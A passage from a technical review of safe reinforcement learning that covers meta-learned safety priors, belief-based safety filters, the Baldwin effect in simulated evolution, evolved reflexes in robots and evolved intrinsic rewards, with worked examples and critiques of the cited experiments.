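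$$\frac{C}{\xi^{2}\varepsilon^{2}(1-\gamma)^{5}},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall in reward, and $C$ is the number of tasks needed to cover all but a fraction $\delta$ of the distribution. Halving the fallback's margin at least quadruples the samples, since $C$ also grows when the margin shrinks.

Whether meta-training helps depends on $C$. If tasks vary in one respect and cluster around a typical value, $C$ grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. If they spread evenly over $d$ independent respects, $C$ grows as $\varepsilon^{-d}$, so when $d = 10$, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies $C$ by 1,024. The best earlier method without a training phase has a bound that grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Ni and Kamgarpour concede that training offers little benefit over that method when $C$ is large.

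They also prove a matching lower bound, using a family of tasks that differ only in one transition probability at the end of a branching path. On these tasks, every algorithm needs as many samples as theirs, up to logarithmic factors, to return a near-optimal feasible policy. This holds even for algorithms that can query any state and violate the constraint while learning. So in the worst case, an agent with a suitable fallback needs hardly any more samples to explore safely than it would if it could ignore the constraint while learning.

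The proof requires impractically large numbers of tasks and episodes. The guarantee holds with probability at least $1-26\delta-9\delta\ln C$. If 100 tasks cover the distribution and the designer wants 99% confidence, $\delta$ has to be about 0.00015, and the first training sample must contain $\ln^2(\delta)/\delta^2$, or about 3.5 billion, tasks. In the example with $\gamma=0.9$ and $v_s=1$, an agent with a planned lifetime of a million episodes would have to run the fallback for about 77,000 of them before it first raised $\alpha$ to 5%. A practical version would use fewer tasks and fallback episodes and give up part of the guarantee.

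Long lifetimes, on the other hand, widen the confidence intervals only slightly. The designer fixes the number of episodes $K$ in advance, and the intervals widen with the square root of its logarithm. Planning for a billion episodes instead of a million widens them by 13%. This is far better than the exponential decay of a bare starting weight, but it assumes that the task never changes. It also requires the fallback. In a variant that runs each candidate directly, Ni and Kamgarpour can only bound the total violation, by the sum of a term that grows as $\sqrt{K}$ and a small term that grows as $K$.

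### The gridworld test

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid, where the agent must reach a goal while limiting its time in unsafe cells. Tasks differ only in how often a random move replaces the one the agent chose. The best route is a shortcut between two unsafe areas when this noise is low, and a longer path along the edge when it is high. The noise level followed a bell curve centred on 0.3 and cut off at 0 and 0.5. They used the best policy for a noise level of 0.5 as the fallback, because any policy that is feasible at that level is also feasible at every lower one.

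They compared their method on ten new tasks with three others, two of which have no training phase. All four started from the same fallback and none broke the safety limit while exploring, so the experiment can't show that the new method is safer than the others. The new method lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of the others, which is evidence that the library speeds up learning.

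The limit allowed occasional unsafe steps. Entering an unsafe cell incurred a cost of 10, and the expected discounted cost had to stay below 1.5. With $\gamma=0.9$, entering such a cell after five steps adds a discounted cost of 5.9, so a policy could do this in one of every four episodes and still meet the limit.

### When no policy is safe on every task

The proof assumes that some policy is feasible with a margin on every possible task. Ni and Kamgarpour give the example of driving, where the assumption holds if one policy avoids all collisions in every task. The assumption can fail with only two tasks. Suppose a conveyor belt carries a robot towards a fork. The robot can steer left or right, but it can't stop. In task A the left branch ends in a crusher, and in task B the right one does. The robot senses its position but nothing that distinguishes the tasks, so no single policy avoids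 the crusher in both.

A policy that steers left with probability $q$ destroys the robot with probability $q$ in task A and $1-q$ in task B. If the limit allows this in at most 10% of episodes, task A requires $q\le 0.1$ and task B requires $q\ge 0.9$, so no policy is feasible on both, even though each task has a perfectly safe policy.

A better algorithm would not help, because whatever the robot does in its first episode, it faces at least a 50% chance of destruction in one of the two tasks. Safe exploration always requires a first policy that is feasible on whichever task comes up, so the need for such a policy is not specific to this proof. The extra margin $\xi$ lets the agent try other policies. The assumption is mild for a robot that can stand still without harm, but much stronger for an aircraft in flight.

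The other main assumption is that the new task comes from the training distribution. If it doesn't, the fallback may be unsafe from the start. The agent's checks offer some protection, since an unfamiliar task will tend to produce averages that disagree with the recorded ones, but they are slow. In the numerical example, a safety score 1 point lower than predicted, on a scale from −10 to 10, would take about 4,800 episodes to detect. The agent would then discard one candidate after another, and the algorithm doesn't specify what to do if the library is empty.

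### Earlier guarantees for gradient-based learners

Older methods put the safety prior in the starting weights and let the inner learner change those weights. Their guarantees are weaker in ways that matter for whether a safety disposition lasts.

Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bounded the violation averaged over a sequence of tasks. With $m$ learning steps on each of $T$ tasks, and under idealized conditions, their bound is of the order

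$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T}+D^2},$$

where $D$ measures how far the best policies for the tasks lie from the best common starting point. Similar tasks therefore give a lower bound. But the average covers only the policy returned at the end of each task, not the ones the learner tried on the way. It also lets tasks offset each other: nine tasks that finish one unit below the limit cancel one that finishes nine units above it.

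The proof also requires the starting policy to give every action some minimum probability in every state, because otherwise a term in the bound could become infinite. This requirement makes sense for a learner that must be able to discover any optimal policy, but it excludes the most durable kind of prior, one that gives a fatal action zero probability. The theorem therefore covers only learners that sometimes try the fatal action.

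Cho and Sun's method places a ceiling on cost in both loops. They trained simulated robots to move in circles or press buttons among hazards, with five updates per task, and then tested them outside the training ranges. In one environment, the number of hazards rose from 3–7 to 7–12, the circles grew, and the cost limit fell from 10 to 5. They report that costs stayed below the tighter limit, while the methods they compared were unstable or exceeded it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from three training runs with very small networks, and the proof doesn't cover it because they replaced the theory's measure of step size to make the calculation manageable. They acknowledge that this can compromise the guarantee of steady improvement.

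Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, came closest to safe exploration with this approach. If the starting policy is safe on every task, each of their updates produces another safe policy that performs at least as well. Under strict safety, however, the policy is near-optimal only for a tighter limit than the real one, and getting near-optimality for the real limit means accepting a bounded violation. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that the guarantee assumes the agent knows the new task, which removes the uncertainty that makes exploration dangerous. Moeini and colleagues, who have a rival method, later ran the original code on simulated running robots and found that it earned high returns but did not reduce violations as it adapted.

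### Safety that depends on what the agent believes

At the fork, the robot's danger depends on what it knows as well as where it is. Suppose it can tap the belt on the way, and the echo differs between the two tasks. A policy based only on position cannot use the echo, but one that also includes a belief about the task can use it to steer away from the crusher every time.

Li and colleagues, whose safety standard is the probability of never entering the unsafe region, build this idea into the definition of a state. Their *information state* combines the physical state with the agent's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible task. After every observation, the agent updates the belief by Bayes' rule. For an information state $s$ and an action $u$, the highest achievable probability of staying safe forever satisfies

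$$Q^*(s,u)=g(s)\sum_{o}P(o\mid s,u)\,\max_{u'}Q^*(s_o,u').$$

Here $g(s)$ is 1 if the agent is currently safe and 0 if it isn't, $o$ is the next observation, and $s_o$ is the information state that follows it. If the robot assigns each task a probability of 0.5 and cannot tap the belt, the value before the fork is 0.5. If it can tap the belt, the value is 1. The method therefore gives a value even where safe exploration is impossible, and it assigns a higher value to an agent that can gather information before committing itself.

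However, a function that is zero everywhere also satisfies the equation. The researchers therefore train the agent on their version of the equation, in which the episode may end at any step with probability $1-\gamma_h$, and they prove that this version has exactly one solution. Its solution approaches the original value as $\gamma_h$ approaches 1, but any lower $\gamma_h$ introduces a horizon. With $\gamma_h=0.99$, the imagined episode ends after 99 steps on average, and a hazard a thousand steps away has almost no effect on the agent's choices.

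These proofs concern exact beliefs over a finite set of tasks. The agent that Li and colleagues tested uses neural networks to approximate the belief, the safety value and two policies, one that pursues reward and one that maximizes safety. The safety policy's action replaces any proposed action whose estimated safety falls below a threshold. All the weights stay fixed on the new task, so the agent adapts only by updating its belief.

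The tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. In one benchmark, it had to run forwards or backwards as fast as possible without exceeding a speed of 6. In the other, it had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 with a limit of 1.5, so about half the targets were unsafe. PEARL, a standard meta-RL method with no safety mechanism, earned high returns but violated the limit severely. Adding a learned penalty on expected cost to PEARL reduced the violations but did not bring them close to zero. The new agent kept them near zero with competitive returns, averaged over three training runs. The comparison left out the gradient-based methods of the previous section because the researchers couldn't get them to perform satisfactorily with the amount of experience available.

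The result supports the filter more than the theory behind it. Within each benchmark, the robot and its speed limit were the same on every task and only the reward varied, so an agent could stay safe by watching its speed, without knowing which task it faced. Testing belief-dependent safety would require hiding the hazard, as the fork does.

### Adapting in context with frozen weights

Moeini and colleagues hid the hazards from their agent. The agent reads up to 1,500 steps of its own history, including the costs it has incurred, and the amount of cost it may still incur in the current episode. Its weights don't change after training. In the simplest environment, it moves on a nine-by-nine grid with 25 obstacles. It senses only its own position, so it has to find the obstacles by running into them.

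Training penalizes only the episodes that exceed the budget, and the size of the penalty depends on the worst of them. If this procedure converges, it provably converges to a policy that earns the most reward possible while keeping the expected cost of every episode within budget. The proof does not establish that the procedure converges, and it does not cover tasks from another distribution, the kind used in the later experiments.

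Obstacles and goals tended to lie near the centre of the map, where the agent starts, in training and near the edge in the tests. The chance that a cell holds an obstacle was proportional to $e^{-0.5d}$ in training and to $e^{0.5d}$ in the tests, where $d$ is its distance from the centre. A cell beside the centre was about ten times as likely to be chosen as a corner in training, and about a tenth as likely in the tests. The shift is only partial, because the two distributions for a single obstacle still overlap by about half. The researchers' proof that they separate completely applies only as the 0.5 in the exponent grows without limit.

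As the history grew, the agent's returns rose and its costs fell, both on the grid and with two simulated robots in continuous space. Nearly all episodes stayed within budget. A comparison agent, trained to imitate the training histories of a safe learning algorithm, did well on the grid, but with the simulated robots its returns rose and its costs did not fall. On a separate running task, its costs rose as it gathered experience. A longer history makes an agent safer only if the agent has been trained to use the costs recorded in it.

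The budgets were generous, allowing one to ten collisions per episode of at most 30 steps on the grid. The results also cover only lifetimes that fit in the agent's 1,500-step context window, since each training lifetime consisted of 50 episodes of up to 30 steps. In a longer lifetime, the record of the earliest collisions would drop out of the window, and whether the agent would then walk into the same obstacles again is an open question.

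### Can context override a frozen disposition?

No weight update can erase what this agent has learned, but its behaviour can still change. When Moeini and colleagues raised the budget in the input, the agent explored more boldly and earned higher returns with the same weights. They intended this, since the agent had learned to respect whatever budget it received, not to avoid obstacles as such. However, a fault or an intruder can loosen the constraint by changing this one number, without altering the network.

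Misleading experience could have a similar effect, even in an agent that reasons perfectly. Suppose the robot at the fork knows that its echo sensor is right 90% of the time, starts with even odds and treats each reading as independent. If the sensor sticks and indicates three times that the left branch is safe, the odds that it is safe become $0.9^3:0.1^3$, or 729 to 1. The robot steers left and, in task A, ends up in the crusher, although its weights are intact and its inference was correct given what it knew about the sensor.

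A safety filter helps against a policy's mistaken belief only if it doesn't rely on the same belief. Li and colleagues' filter judges actions using the belief that also guides the policy, so a misleading history could lead the policy to propose a dangerous action and the filter to approve it. A fixed speed cap can't fail this way because it ignores the history, but it also can't use the echo. None of these experiments gave an agent a deliberately misleading history, so this weakness is inferred from how the agents work rather than from an observed failure.

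### What the proofs assume about the cost signal

All of these methods assume that the agent receives a correct numerical measure of harm, both in training and during its lifetime. The theorems apply only to this measured harm. If a sensor misses half of the robot's entries into a hazard zone, a policy that appears to be exactly at the limit does twice the permitted harm, even though the proofs still hold.

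The method of Ni and Kamgarpour could detect some of these faults. If the sensor worked in training and fails afterwards, the measured scores will eventually differ from the recorded ones. But if the simulator and the real sensor both miss the same hazard, predictions will match measurements, and the agent will move with growing confidence towards a dangerous policy. Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove the risk from unmodelled hazards, and that choosing a budget may take expert knowledge.

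These methods also need a cost signal throughout the agent's life, which limits where they apply. A warehouse robot can count its collisions, but many serious harms appear late, affect someone else or destroy the agent before it can record them. An inherited reflex that responds directly to range-finders, like the one in Grbic and Risi's robot, can act without a cost signal.

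## Simulated evolution of inborn behaviour and fixed reflexes

An outer loop will install a reflex like the one in Grbic and Risi's robot only if robots that have it score better than robots that don't. Even when the hazard is real, a robot that starts out careless may learn the same caution and score nearly as well. Since the 1890s, biologists have discussed when selection turns a learned behaviour into an inborn one, and researchers later studied the question quantitatively in simulations.

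### The Baldwin effect

In 1896, James Mark Baldwin and two other scientists independently described how learning could steer evolution even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. This idea is now called the Baldwin effect. Turney complains in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* that computer scientists tend to remember only half of it.

Learning can help an inborn behaviour evolve. Suppose a behaviour helps an animal reproduce only when it is complete. Without learning, an animal born with most of the behaviour does no better than an animal born with none, so selection favours neither. If both can learn, the one born with more of it completes the behaviour sooner and leaves more offspring, so selection can move the population towards the complete behaviour step by step.

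Learning also has drawbacks, which are often neglected. It takes time and energy, it requires the right experiences, and trial and error may be dangerous. In a stable environment, animals that need to learn less therefore have an advantage, and over many generations an instinct may replace the learned behaviour. Turney gives the example of avoiding snakes by instinct instead of by trial and error. For a safety prior, these drawbacks matter most, because selection makes caution inborn only to the extent that having to learn it during a lifetime is a disadvantage.

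### Twenty connections and a thousand guesses

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes the best-known simulation of the effect. Each simulated organism has a network with 20 possible connections. A separate gene for each connection switches it on, switches it off or leaves it open for learning. The network is useful only if all 20 connections are right, so only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible networks is good. At the start, an average organism has five correct genes, five wrong ones and ten open ones.

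An organism with no wrong genes learns by guessing. It sets all its open connections at random, up to 1,000 times, and stops when it finds the good network. If it succeeds on guess $g$, its fitness is

$$F=1+19\left(1-\frac{g}{1000}\right).$$

An organism born with the complete network has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1. Parents reproduce in proportion to fitness, and their offspring inherit the original genes, including the open ones.

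A population of 1,000 solved the problem quickly when its organisms could learn, whereas evolution without learning never solved it. About three organisms in the first generation have no wrong genes. One with ten open connections finds the good network within its 1,000 guesses 62% of the time, which gives it an expected fitness of about 7.9, while nearly all the others have a fitness of 1. Its genes spread, and the wrong genes disappear from the population.

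The selection pressure then fades as fewer connections remain open. An organism with five open connections needs 32 guesses on average and has an expected fitness of 19.4. With one open connection, it needs two guesses and its expected fitness is 19.96, only 0.2% below that of an organism born with every connection set correctly. Hinton and Nowlan noted that there is very little selective pressure to specify the last few connections genetically. If the open connections stood for caution, evolution would have produced a population in which every member learns caution quickly but is born without part of it.

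### Did the simulation show the Baldwin effect?

Fontanari and Santos (2017) argue in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* that Hinton and Nowlan showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. Showing that a learned behaviour becomes inborn would also require the open genes to disappear, and many remained in the original simulation. When Fontanari and Santos repeated the simulation, the whole population had an open gene at the same one of the 20 positions by generation 91. Because the model has no mutation, that population could never evolve the complete inborn network.

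They then ran between 100,000 and 100 million simulations per setting and followed each until the inborn network had taken over or become impossible. With learning, it took over in 16.7% of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. In the rest, the complete behaviour never became inborn. They estimated the probability without learning at about one in ten million, by extending a curve fitted to easier cases. By that estimate, learning made the inborn solution more than a million times as likely, which is strong evidence that the Baldwin effect occurs in this model.

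Learned behaviour was less likely to become inborn when learning was easier. If organisms can make more guesses, each guess reduces their fitness less, so organisms with a few open genes are almost as fit as those with none. The inborn network took over most often when organisms could make roughly 250 guesses, and less often above that. Fontanari and Santos also let the number of guesses evolve. Selection favoured organisms that could make more guesses, which pushed the population past the range in which learned behaviour was most likely to become inborn.

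### When learners acquire caution cheaply

Social learning can further reduce the fitness disadvantage of learning. In *The forces at hand* (Le, 2026), organisms in the same model can base their guesses on what successful members of the previous generation did. Le proves that even with this copying, an extra open gene never increases expected fitness in an unchanging environment once the wrong genes have gone. In one comparison, each additional open gene lowered fitness by 0.21 points without copying and by 0.0085 points with the strongest form of copying tested there.

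Such a small disadvantage left the outcome largely to chance. Starting from 80% open genes, populations without copying had 14% after 400 generations, and populations with strong copying still had 80%. In runs of 3,000 generations, 27.5% of the gene positions ended up permanently open and the rest permanently fixed. Selection for a particular balance would have held positions at intermediate levels instead. *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* (Harvey, 1993) had already examined such genetic drift, using the open genes that persist in Hinton and Nowlan's model as a case study.

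Selection can also favour leaving a behaviour to learning, but in this model only if the environment changes. When Le flipped the correct setting of one random connection in 5% of generations, and organisms relied fully on copying, selection favoured open genes in all twelve runs. An outer loop that moves the hazards should likewise favour robots that learn where they are. It can still favour an inborn response to whatever stays constant, such as a low range-finder reading.

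Evolution may also make a behaviour faster to learn without making it inborn. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) evolved the bodies of simulated creatures, each of which learned to move from scratch over five million steps. Within about ten generations, descendants learned early in life what their ancestors had learned late, because their bodies were more stable and used less energy. An outer loop that sped up the learning of caution in this way would shorten the dangerous period, but the learner would still start out careless.

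There is little evidence from more complex tasks. *Personality Requires Struggle* (Resendez Prado, 2026) describes agents in which eight small evolved networks adjust the choices of a fixed chess program, and a Hebbian rule changes the networks' connections during each game. After 50 generations, Resendez Prado switched learning off in one evolved agent. Its moves then matched those of Maia2, a model of human play, 44.1% of the time, compared with 52% with learning on and 22.5% for the chess program alone. Resendez Prado interprets this as partial genetic assimilation, meaning that evolution had built some of the learned behaviour into the inherited weights.

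The comparison with the bare chess program only weakly supports that conclusion. Ten populations that evolved without learning reached an average of 41.8%, so ordinary selection could account for most of the result. Final fitness did not differ significantly between populations with learning (0.471) and without it (0.485). Resendez Prado does not claim to have fully demonstrated the Baldwin effect. Doing so would require tracking inherited behaviour over hundreds of generations.

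### Rare hazards

Let $q$ be the share of lifetimes in which a learner meets a hazard, and $c$ the share of its fitness that it loses by meeting the hazard unprepared. The advantage of inborn caution, which geneticists call its selection coefficient, is then roughly

$$s=q\,c.$$

For the last open connection in Hinton and Nowlan's model, $q$ is 1 and $c$ is about 0.002. A robot that can learn caution from a few harmless bumps is in a similar position. If a robot's first mistake is fatal, $c$ is 1 and learning cannot replace inborn caution, but $q$ may be tiny.

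If a hazard kills an unprepared robot in 1 of 10,000 lifetimes, caution has a selective advantage of $s=0.0001$. Selection usually outweighs chance only when the population size multiplied by $s$ is well above 1. Grbic and Risi used a population of 480, for which the product is 0.048. Even if every robot in that population were unprepared, the hazard would kill one about every 21 generations, so in most generations caution would make no difference to who reproduces.

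Under fitness-proportional selection, where a robot's expected number of offspring is proportional to its fitness, a standard formula from population genetics gives a single cautious mutant a 0.218% chance of taking over the population, compared with 0.208% for a mutation with no effect. If caution also slows the robot enough to lower its fitness by 0.1%, that loss is ten times the benefit, and selection works against caution.

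A larger penalty cannot solve this. Death already reduces a robot's offspring to zero, so multiplying the penalty by a thousand changes nothing.

Truncation selection, in which only the best-scoring robots reproduce, amplifies small differences that show up in every robot's score. Suppose robots' scores have a standard deviation of 1% of the average, and carelessness reliably lowers a robot's score by 0.01%, perhaps because the designers deduct points for estimated risk. If only the best tenth reproduce, the selection coefficient rises from 0.0001 to about 0.018. But truncation doesn't amplify the effect of a rare fatal accident, because a careless robot that never meets the hazard scores as well as a cautious one. Carelessness still keeps a robot from becoming a parent in only 1 of 10,000 lifetimes. Because only 48 of the 480 robots become parents, chance also plays a larger role than before.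 The population behaves like one of about 50, and the product of population size and selection coefficient falls to roughly 0.005.

Oversampling the hazard is much more effective. If the designers make it kill unprepared robots in a tenth of simulated lifetimes, $s$ is 0.1, and the product is 48 under fitness-proportional selection and about 5 when only the best tenth reproduce, so selection now dominates. However, the robots evolve as though the hazard were 1,000 times as common as it is, so selection will favour caution even if it otherwise lowers their fitness by up to 10%, when the real risk justifies a loss of only 0.01%. Oversampling also can't install caution towards a hazard that the designers didn't think to simulate.

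### The evolved instinct network

Grbic and Risi's experiment avoids the problem of rarity, because the same four hazard zones are present in every lifetime. A step inside a zone carries a penalty of 10, about as much as 16 steps at the starting point, where the penalty per step is the robot's distance from the goal, 0.64. In the evolutionary run that Grbic and Risi show in detail, the robots learned to stay out of the zones before they learned to reach the goals.

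The reflex, which Grbic and Risi call an instinct network, does not receive the learning network's proposed movement as input. It outputs a movement of its own and a weight $s$ (not the selection coefficient). The robot executes $s$ times the learning network's movement plus $1-s$ times the reflex's. For example, if the learning network proposes moving 0.08 units towards a hazard, and the reflex outputs $s=0.25$ and a movement of 0.06 units away from it, the robot moves 0.025 units away.

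The genetic algorithm that evolves both networks gradually reduces the standard deviation of its mutations from 0.01 to 0.001. It also copies the best robot's inheritance unchanged into the next generation.

During a lifetime, the learning algorithm updates the policy as if the robot had executed the movement the policy proposed, even when the reflex changed it. If the policy proposes driving into a hazard and the reflex turns this into a safe movement that earns a good reward, the update makes the same proposal more likely. This has little time to matter in a lifetime with one update, but over a long lifetime it could produce the hidden decay described earlier, in which the robot stays safe while its own policy becomes less safe.

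Grbic and Risi tested several combinations of evolved and random networks and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. The goal score is the sum of the robot's negative distances from the goal during its last run, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Robot | Violations | Goal score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evolved policy and evolved reflex | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Evolved starting weights, no reflex | 0.03 | −11.3 |
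| Random starting weights, no reflex (plain RL) | 75.9 | −13.3 |
| Evolved policy with its reflex removed | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Random policy with the evolved reflex | 33.4 | −13.7 |

A robot that never moved would have no violations and a goal score of about −12.7, since it would stay 0.64 units from the goal for all 20 steps. Plain reinforcement learning did slightly worse after its single update.

### What the reflex contributed

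The reflex improved the robots' ability to reach goals while staying safe, but it did not make them safer than evolved starting weights alone. The difference between 0.05 and 0.03 is a step or two across all the repetitions. Without the reflex, the average goal score was barely better than that of a motionless robot, and the standard deviation was 10.4, so some robots did well and others did worse than if they had stood still. One likely reason is that robots without a reflex must store their avoidance in the same weights that they change to find the goal.

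Most of the avoidance in the complete robot also seems to have come from its policy. The robot had 8.6 violations with the evolved policy and no reflex, and 33.4 with the evolved reflex and a random policy. Grbic and Risi write that the reflex alone can steer a robot with a random policy away from hazards, which overstates the result. The reflex prevented somewhat more than half of the violations that occurred with plain reinforcement learning, but the robot still had over 600 times as many as when the reflex was paired with the policy it had evolved with. Their two-page conference version, *Safer reinforcement learning through evolved instincts* (2020), uses the more careful phrase "minimizing collisions".

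The poor result with a random policy matters for persistence because the reflex evolved to correct one particular policy, and lifetime learning gradually turns that policy into a different one. The reflex does not receive the policy's proposals as input, so it cannot adjust to the change. After thousands of updates, the policy may be as poorly matched to the reflex as a random one, although a policy penalized for violations all that time should at least commit fewer of them. The experiment shows that a fixed reflex can lose its effect without changing, but it does not show how quickly that happens in a robot that keeps learning.

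It also provides little evidence about new hazards, because the tests used the same hazard zones and goals that the robots had evolved with. The robots sense their own coordinates, so they could have evolved to avoid those four locations rather than to respond to nearby danger in general. Moving the zones after evolution would have shown which was the case.

The reflex is also not an example of learned behaviour becoming inborn. Grbic and Risi decided in advance which network would learn and which would not, so nothing in the reflex was ever learned. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), which also divides a network into evolved and learning layers, warns that such a division does not by itself demonstrate a Baldwin effect.

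### A longer test with new layouts

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, addressed several of these weaknesses without using evolution, which they thought required too much computation. They trained a policy to reach goals in an area without hazards and froze it. They then added 24 hazard zones in a grid and used reinforcement learning to train a reflex that keeps the frozen policy out of them. This reflex does receive the policy's proposed movement as input, so it can respond to policies it has never worked with.

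The reflex's reward at each step was

$$(1-100h)\,m\,r\times 15,$$

where $h$ is 1 in a hazard zone and 0 elsewhere, $m$ is the share of control that the reflex leaves to the policy, and $r$ is the robot's progress towards the goal. The reflex therefore earns most when it stays out of the way of a policy that is making safe progress. As printed, the formula has a flaw. If the robot enters a hazard zone while moving *away* from the goal, $r$ is negative and so is the first factor, so the reflex earns a positive reward for the violation.

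A random policy, combined with the fixed reflex, then had to learn a new task over 300 rounds of about 215 episodes, each 1,000 steps long. In one task, the robot had to press the correct button among eight randomly placed hazards. In the other, it had to cross a grid of 20 hazards and push a box to a goal. On the button task, the median number of violations over ten training runs was 608, or about one per 106 episodes. Both comparison methods had far more. The final reward was slightly lower because the robot moved more carefully.

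One comparison method had no reflex and started from a policy trained among hazards. It kept some of its skill at avoiding them, but violations rose sharply at the start of the box task. The reflex almost completely prevented such violations. This is the best evidence here that a fixed reflex can protect a learner through long training, in new layouts and with a policy the reflex was not developed with.

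However, some of the safety may have come from the new policy, because every learner was also penalised for violations during the new tasks. Grbic and Risi did not remove the reflex afterwards to see what the policy had learned. The hazards also looked the same to the robot's sensors in every task, so the experiments did not test new kinds of hazard. *Bresa* (2025), a later system for robots that touch and push objects, uses a trained network to estimate risk and hand control to a recovery policy when necessary. Its reflex did not evolve either, so we cannot tell from either system whether evolution would find a reflex that works this well.

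### Evolution can also weaken a reflex

Further evolution can change a reflex, even though lifetime learning can't. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) simulated pairs of small wheeled robots that had to find and stay on a patch of food. In some versions, each robot had built-in behaviours for exploring and avoiding obstacles, which competed for control with an evolved network. The fitness score counted only the time the robots spent on the food, with no penalty for collisions.

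Montes-Gonzalez set the strength with which obstacles triggered avoidance to 0.9 and then let evolution adjust it. The strength fell in all three runs, to 0.79, 0.61 and 0.53. The reflex was a disadvantage in this task because the other robot also triggered it, although both robots needed to be on the same patch. The built-in behaviours also interrupted the network's search for food. Robots controlled by the network alone scored 0.587 on average, while those with built-in behaviours scored 0.257 with hand-set strengths and 0.362 with evolved ones.

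The study had only three runs, and it concerns only the outer loop because the robots did no learning during their lifetimes. But avoidance changed in the direction that the formula for the selection coefficient would predict. With no penalty for collisions, $c$ is zero apart from any time that collisions take away from collecting food, so selection does little to preserve avoidance that interferes with performance. A designer who evolves a safe robot and later evolves it further for performance would therefore need to keep harm in the fitness score and keep hazards frequent enough to affect selection.

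## Experiments with evolved and meta-learned rewards

A reflex controls behaviour directly, whereas an intrinsic reward affects it only through learning. A robot that inherits only a penalty for coming near hazards will drive into them at first, because the penalty has no effect until the robot has received it. Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, list this among the disadvantages of learning, since an individual whose behaviour is still forming may damage itself permanently. The advantage of a reward comes later, as it continues to guide each new update.

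Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that every learner needs at least one innate evaluation to tell improvements from mistakes. If an animal had to learn all its evaluations, it would always need another to guide that learning. The outer loop can select the innate evaluation, which may differ from the one the designer would have written.

### The optimal reward

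Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice as a search problem. The designer supplies a fitness function $F$, which scores a whole lifetime, and a distribution $p$ of environments. For each candidate reward function $r$, a learner starts from scratch in an environment $M$, learns from $r$ alone and leaves a history $h$ of everything that happened. The optimal reward is the one whose learners achieve the highest average fitness:

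$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim A(r,M)}\big[F(h)\big].$$

$A(r,M)$ is the agent learning in $M$ with reward $r$. The agent never receives the fitness function $F$ itself. One candidate reward copies $F$, so the optimal reward can't do worse than that copy. In a later paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh and colleagues argue that the chance of doing better creates evolutionary pressure to reward behaviour that increases fitness only indirectly.

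The researchers demonstrated this on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another, in positions that change between lifetimes. An agent gains a point of fitness each time it eats and none for drinking, but it can't eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward that beat the best reward that simply copied fitness also penalised thirst. But only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some rewards made relief from thirst so valuable that the agents didn't eat often enough.

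The penalty helps because the agent is a limited learner. Drinking benefits the agent only later, after a walk, and the penalty gives it an immediate reason to go and drink. An agent that already knew the best behaviour would gain nothing from the penalty. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally that well-chosen internal rewards can compensate for an agent's limitations. An outer loop could likewise find a penalty for a low range-finder reading, which is harmless in itself but reliably comes before a collision.

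Another experiment by Singh and colleagues gives direct evidence of persistence. The grid contained two boxes, and the agent could catch food only in the step after it opened one. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best reward penalized a hungry agent less when a box was half open (−0.01) than when neither was (−0.05). Agents with this reward learned to open boxes, kept opening them while they were empty, and ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents given the best reward that copied fitness could only then start learning that boxes held food.

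So an inherited reward can sustain a behaviour through a long period when the behaviour brings no benefit. Caution might survive a long period without accidents in the same way, provided the penalty responds to something the robot still encounters. For example, a penalty for low range-finder readings would reinforce caution every time the robot came close to an obstacle. If the robot were penalised only for collisions, it would receive no penalty during a safe period, and its caution could fade.

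### A proxy that fails in a new building

The same indirectness can do harm. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 trips in its lifetime and chooses between two corridors on each. Every trip earns one point. One corridor contains a hazard that damages the robot on one trip in ten and loses it 10 points each time, so a trip through that corridor earns zero points on average. In the training buildings, the hazardous corridor is always dark and the safe one is always lit, but the outer loop varies which one is on the left.

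The outer loop compares two rewards, and the robot learns from whichever it inherits:

- One reward copies the score. The robot alternates between the corridors until its first accident and then avoids the corridor where it happened. It almost always has exactly one accident, and its score is about 90.
- The other reward gives a point for taking a lit corridor and nothing for taking a dark one. The robot tries each corridor once and takes the lit one from then on. It makes a single trip past the hazard, which causes 0.1 accidents on average, and its score is 99.

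The outer loop therefore selects the reward for light. In a new building, the hazard is a welding station that lights up its corridor, while the safe corridor is dark. The robot that learns from the score still scores about 90. The robot that learns from light makes 99 trips past the welding station, has about ten accidents and scores 1. Over a longer lifetime of 1,000 trips, the robot that learns from light has about 100 accidents, while the other robot still has one.

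Storing the preference for light in the starting weights would have been safer here. A robot that began with that preference but learned from the score would take the lit corridor until its first accident, after ten trips on average, and then switch corridors. If the designers instead added the reward for light to the score, that reward would have to exceed one point per trip to keep the robot in the wrong corridor permanently.

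Evolution is good at ignoring irrelevant cues. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) evolved small programs that computed rewards in the food-and-water world. Some outperformed the best reward that Singh and colleagues had found by exhaustive search, and adding two or four random inputs barely slowed evolution. This ability offers no protection against the lamp in the corridor, because the lamp predicts danger perfectly throughout training.

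### Rewards that learning can remove

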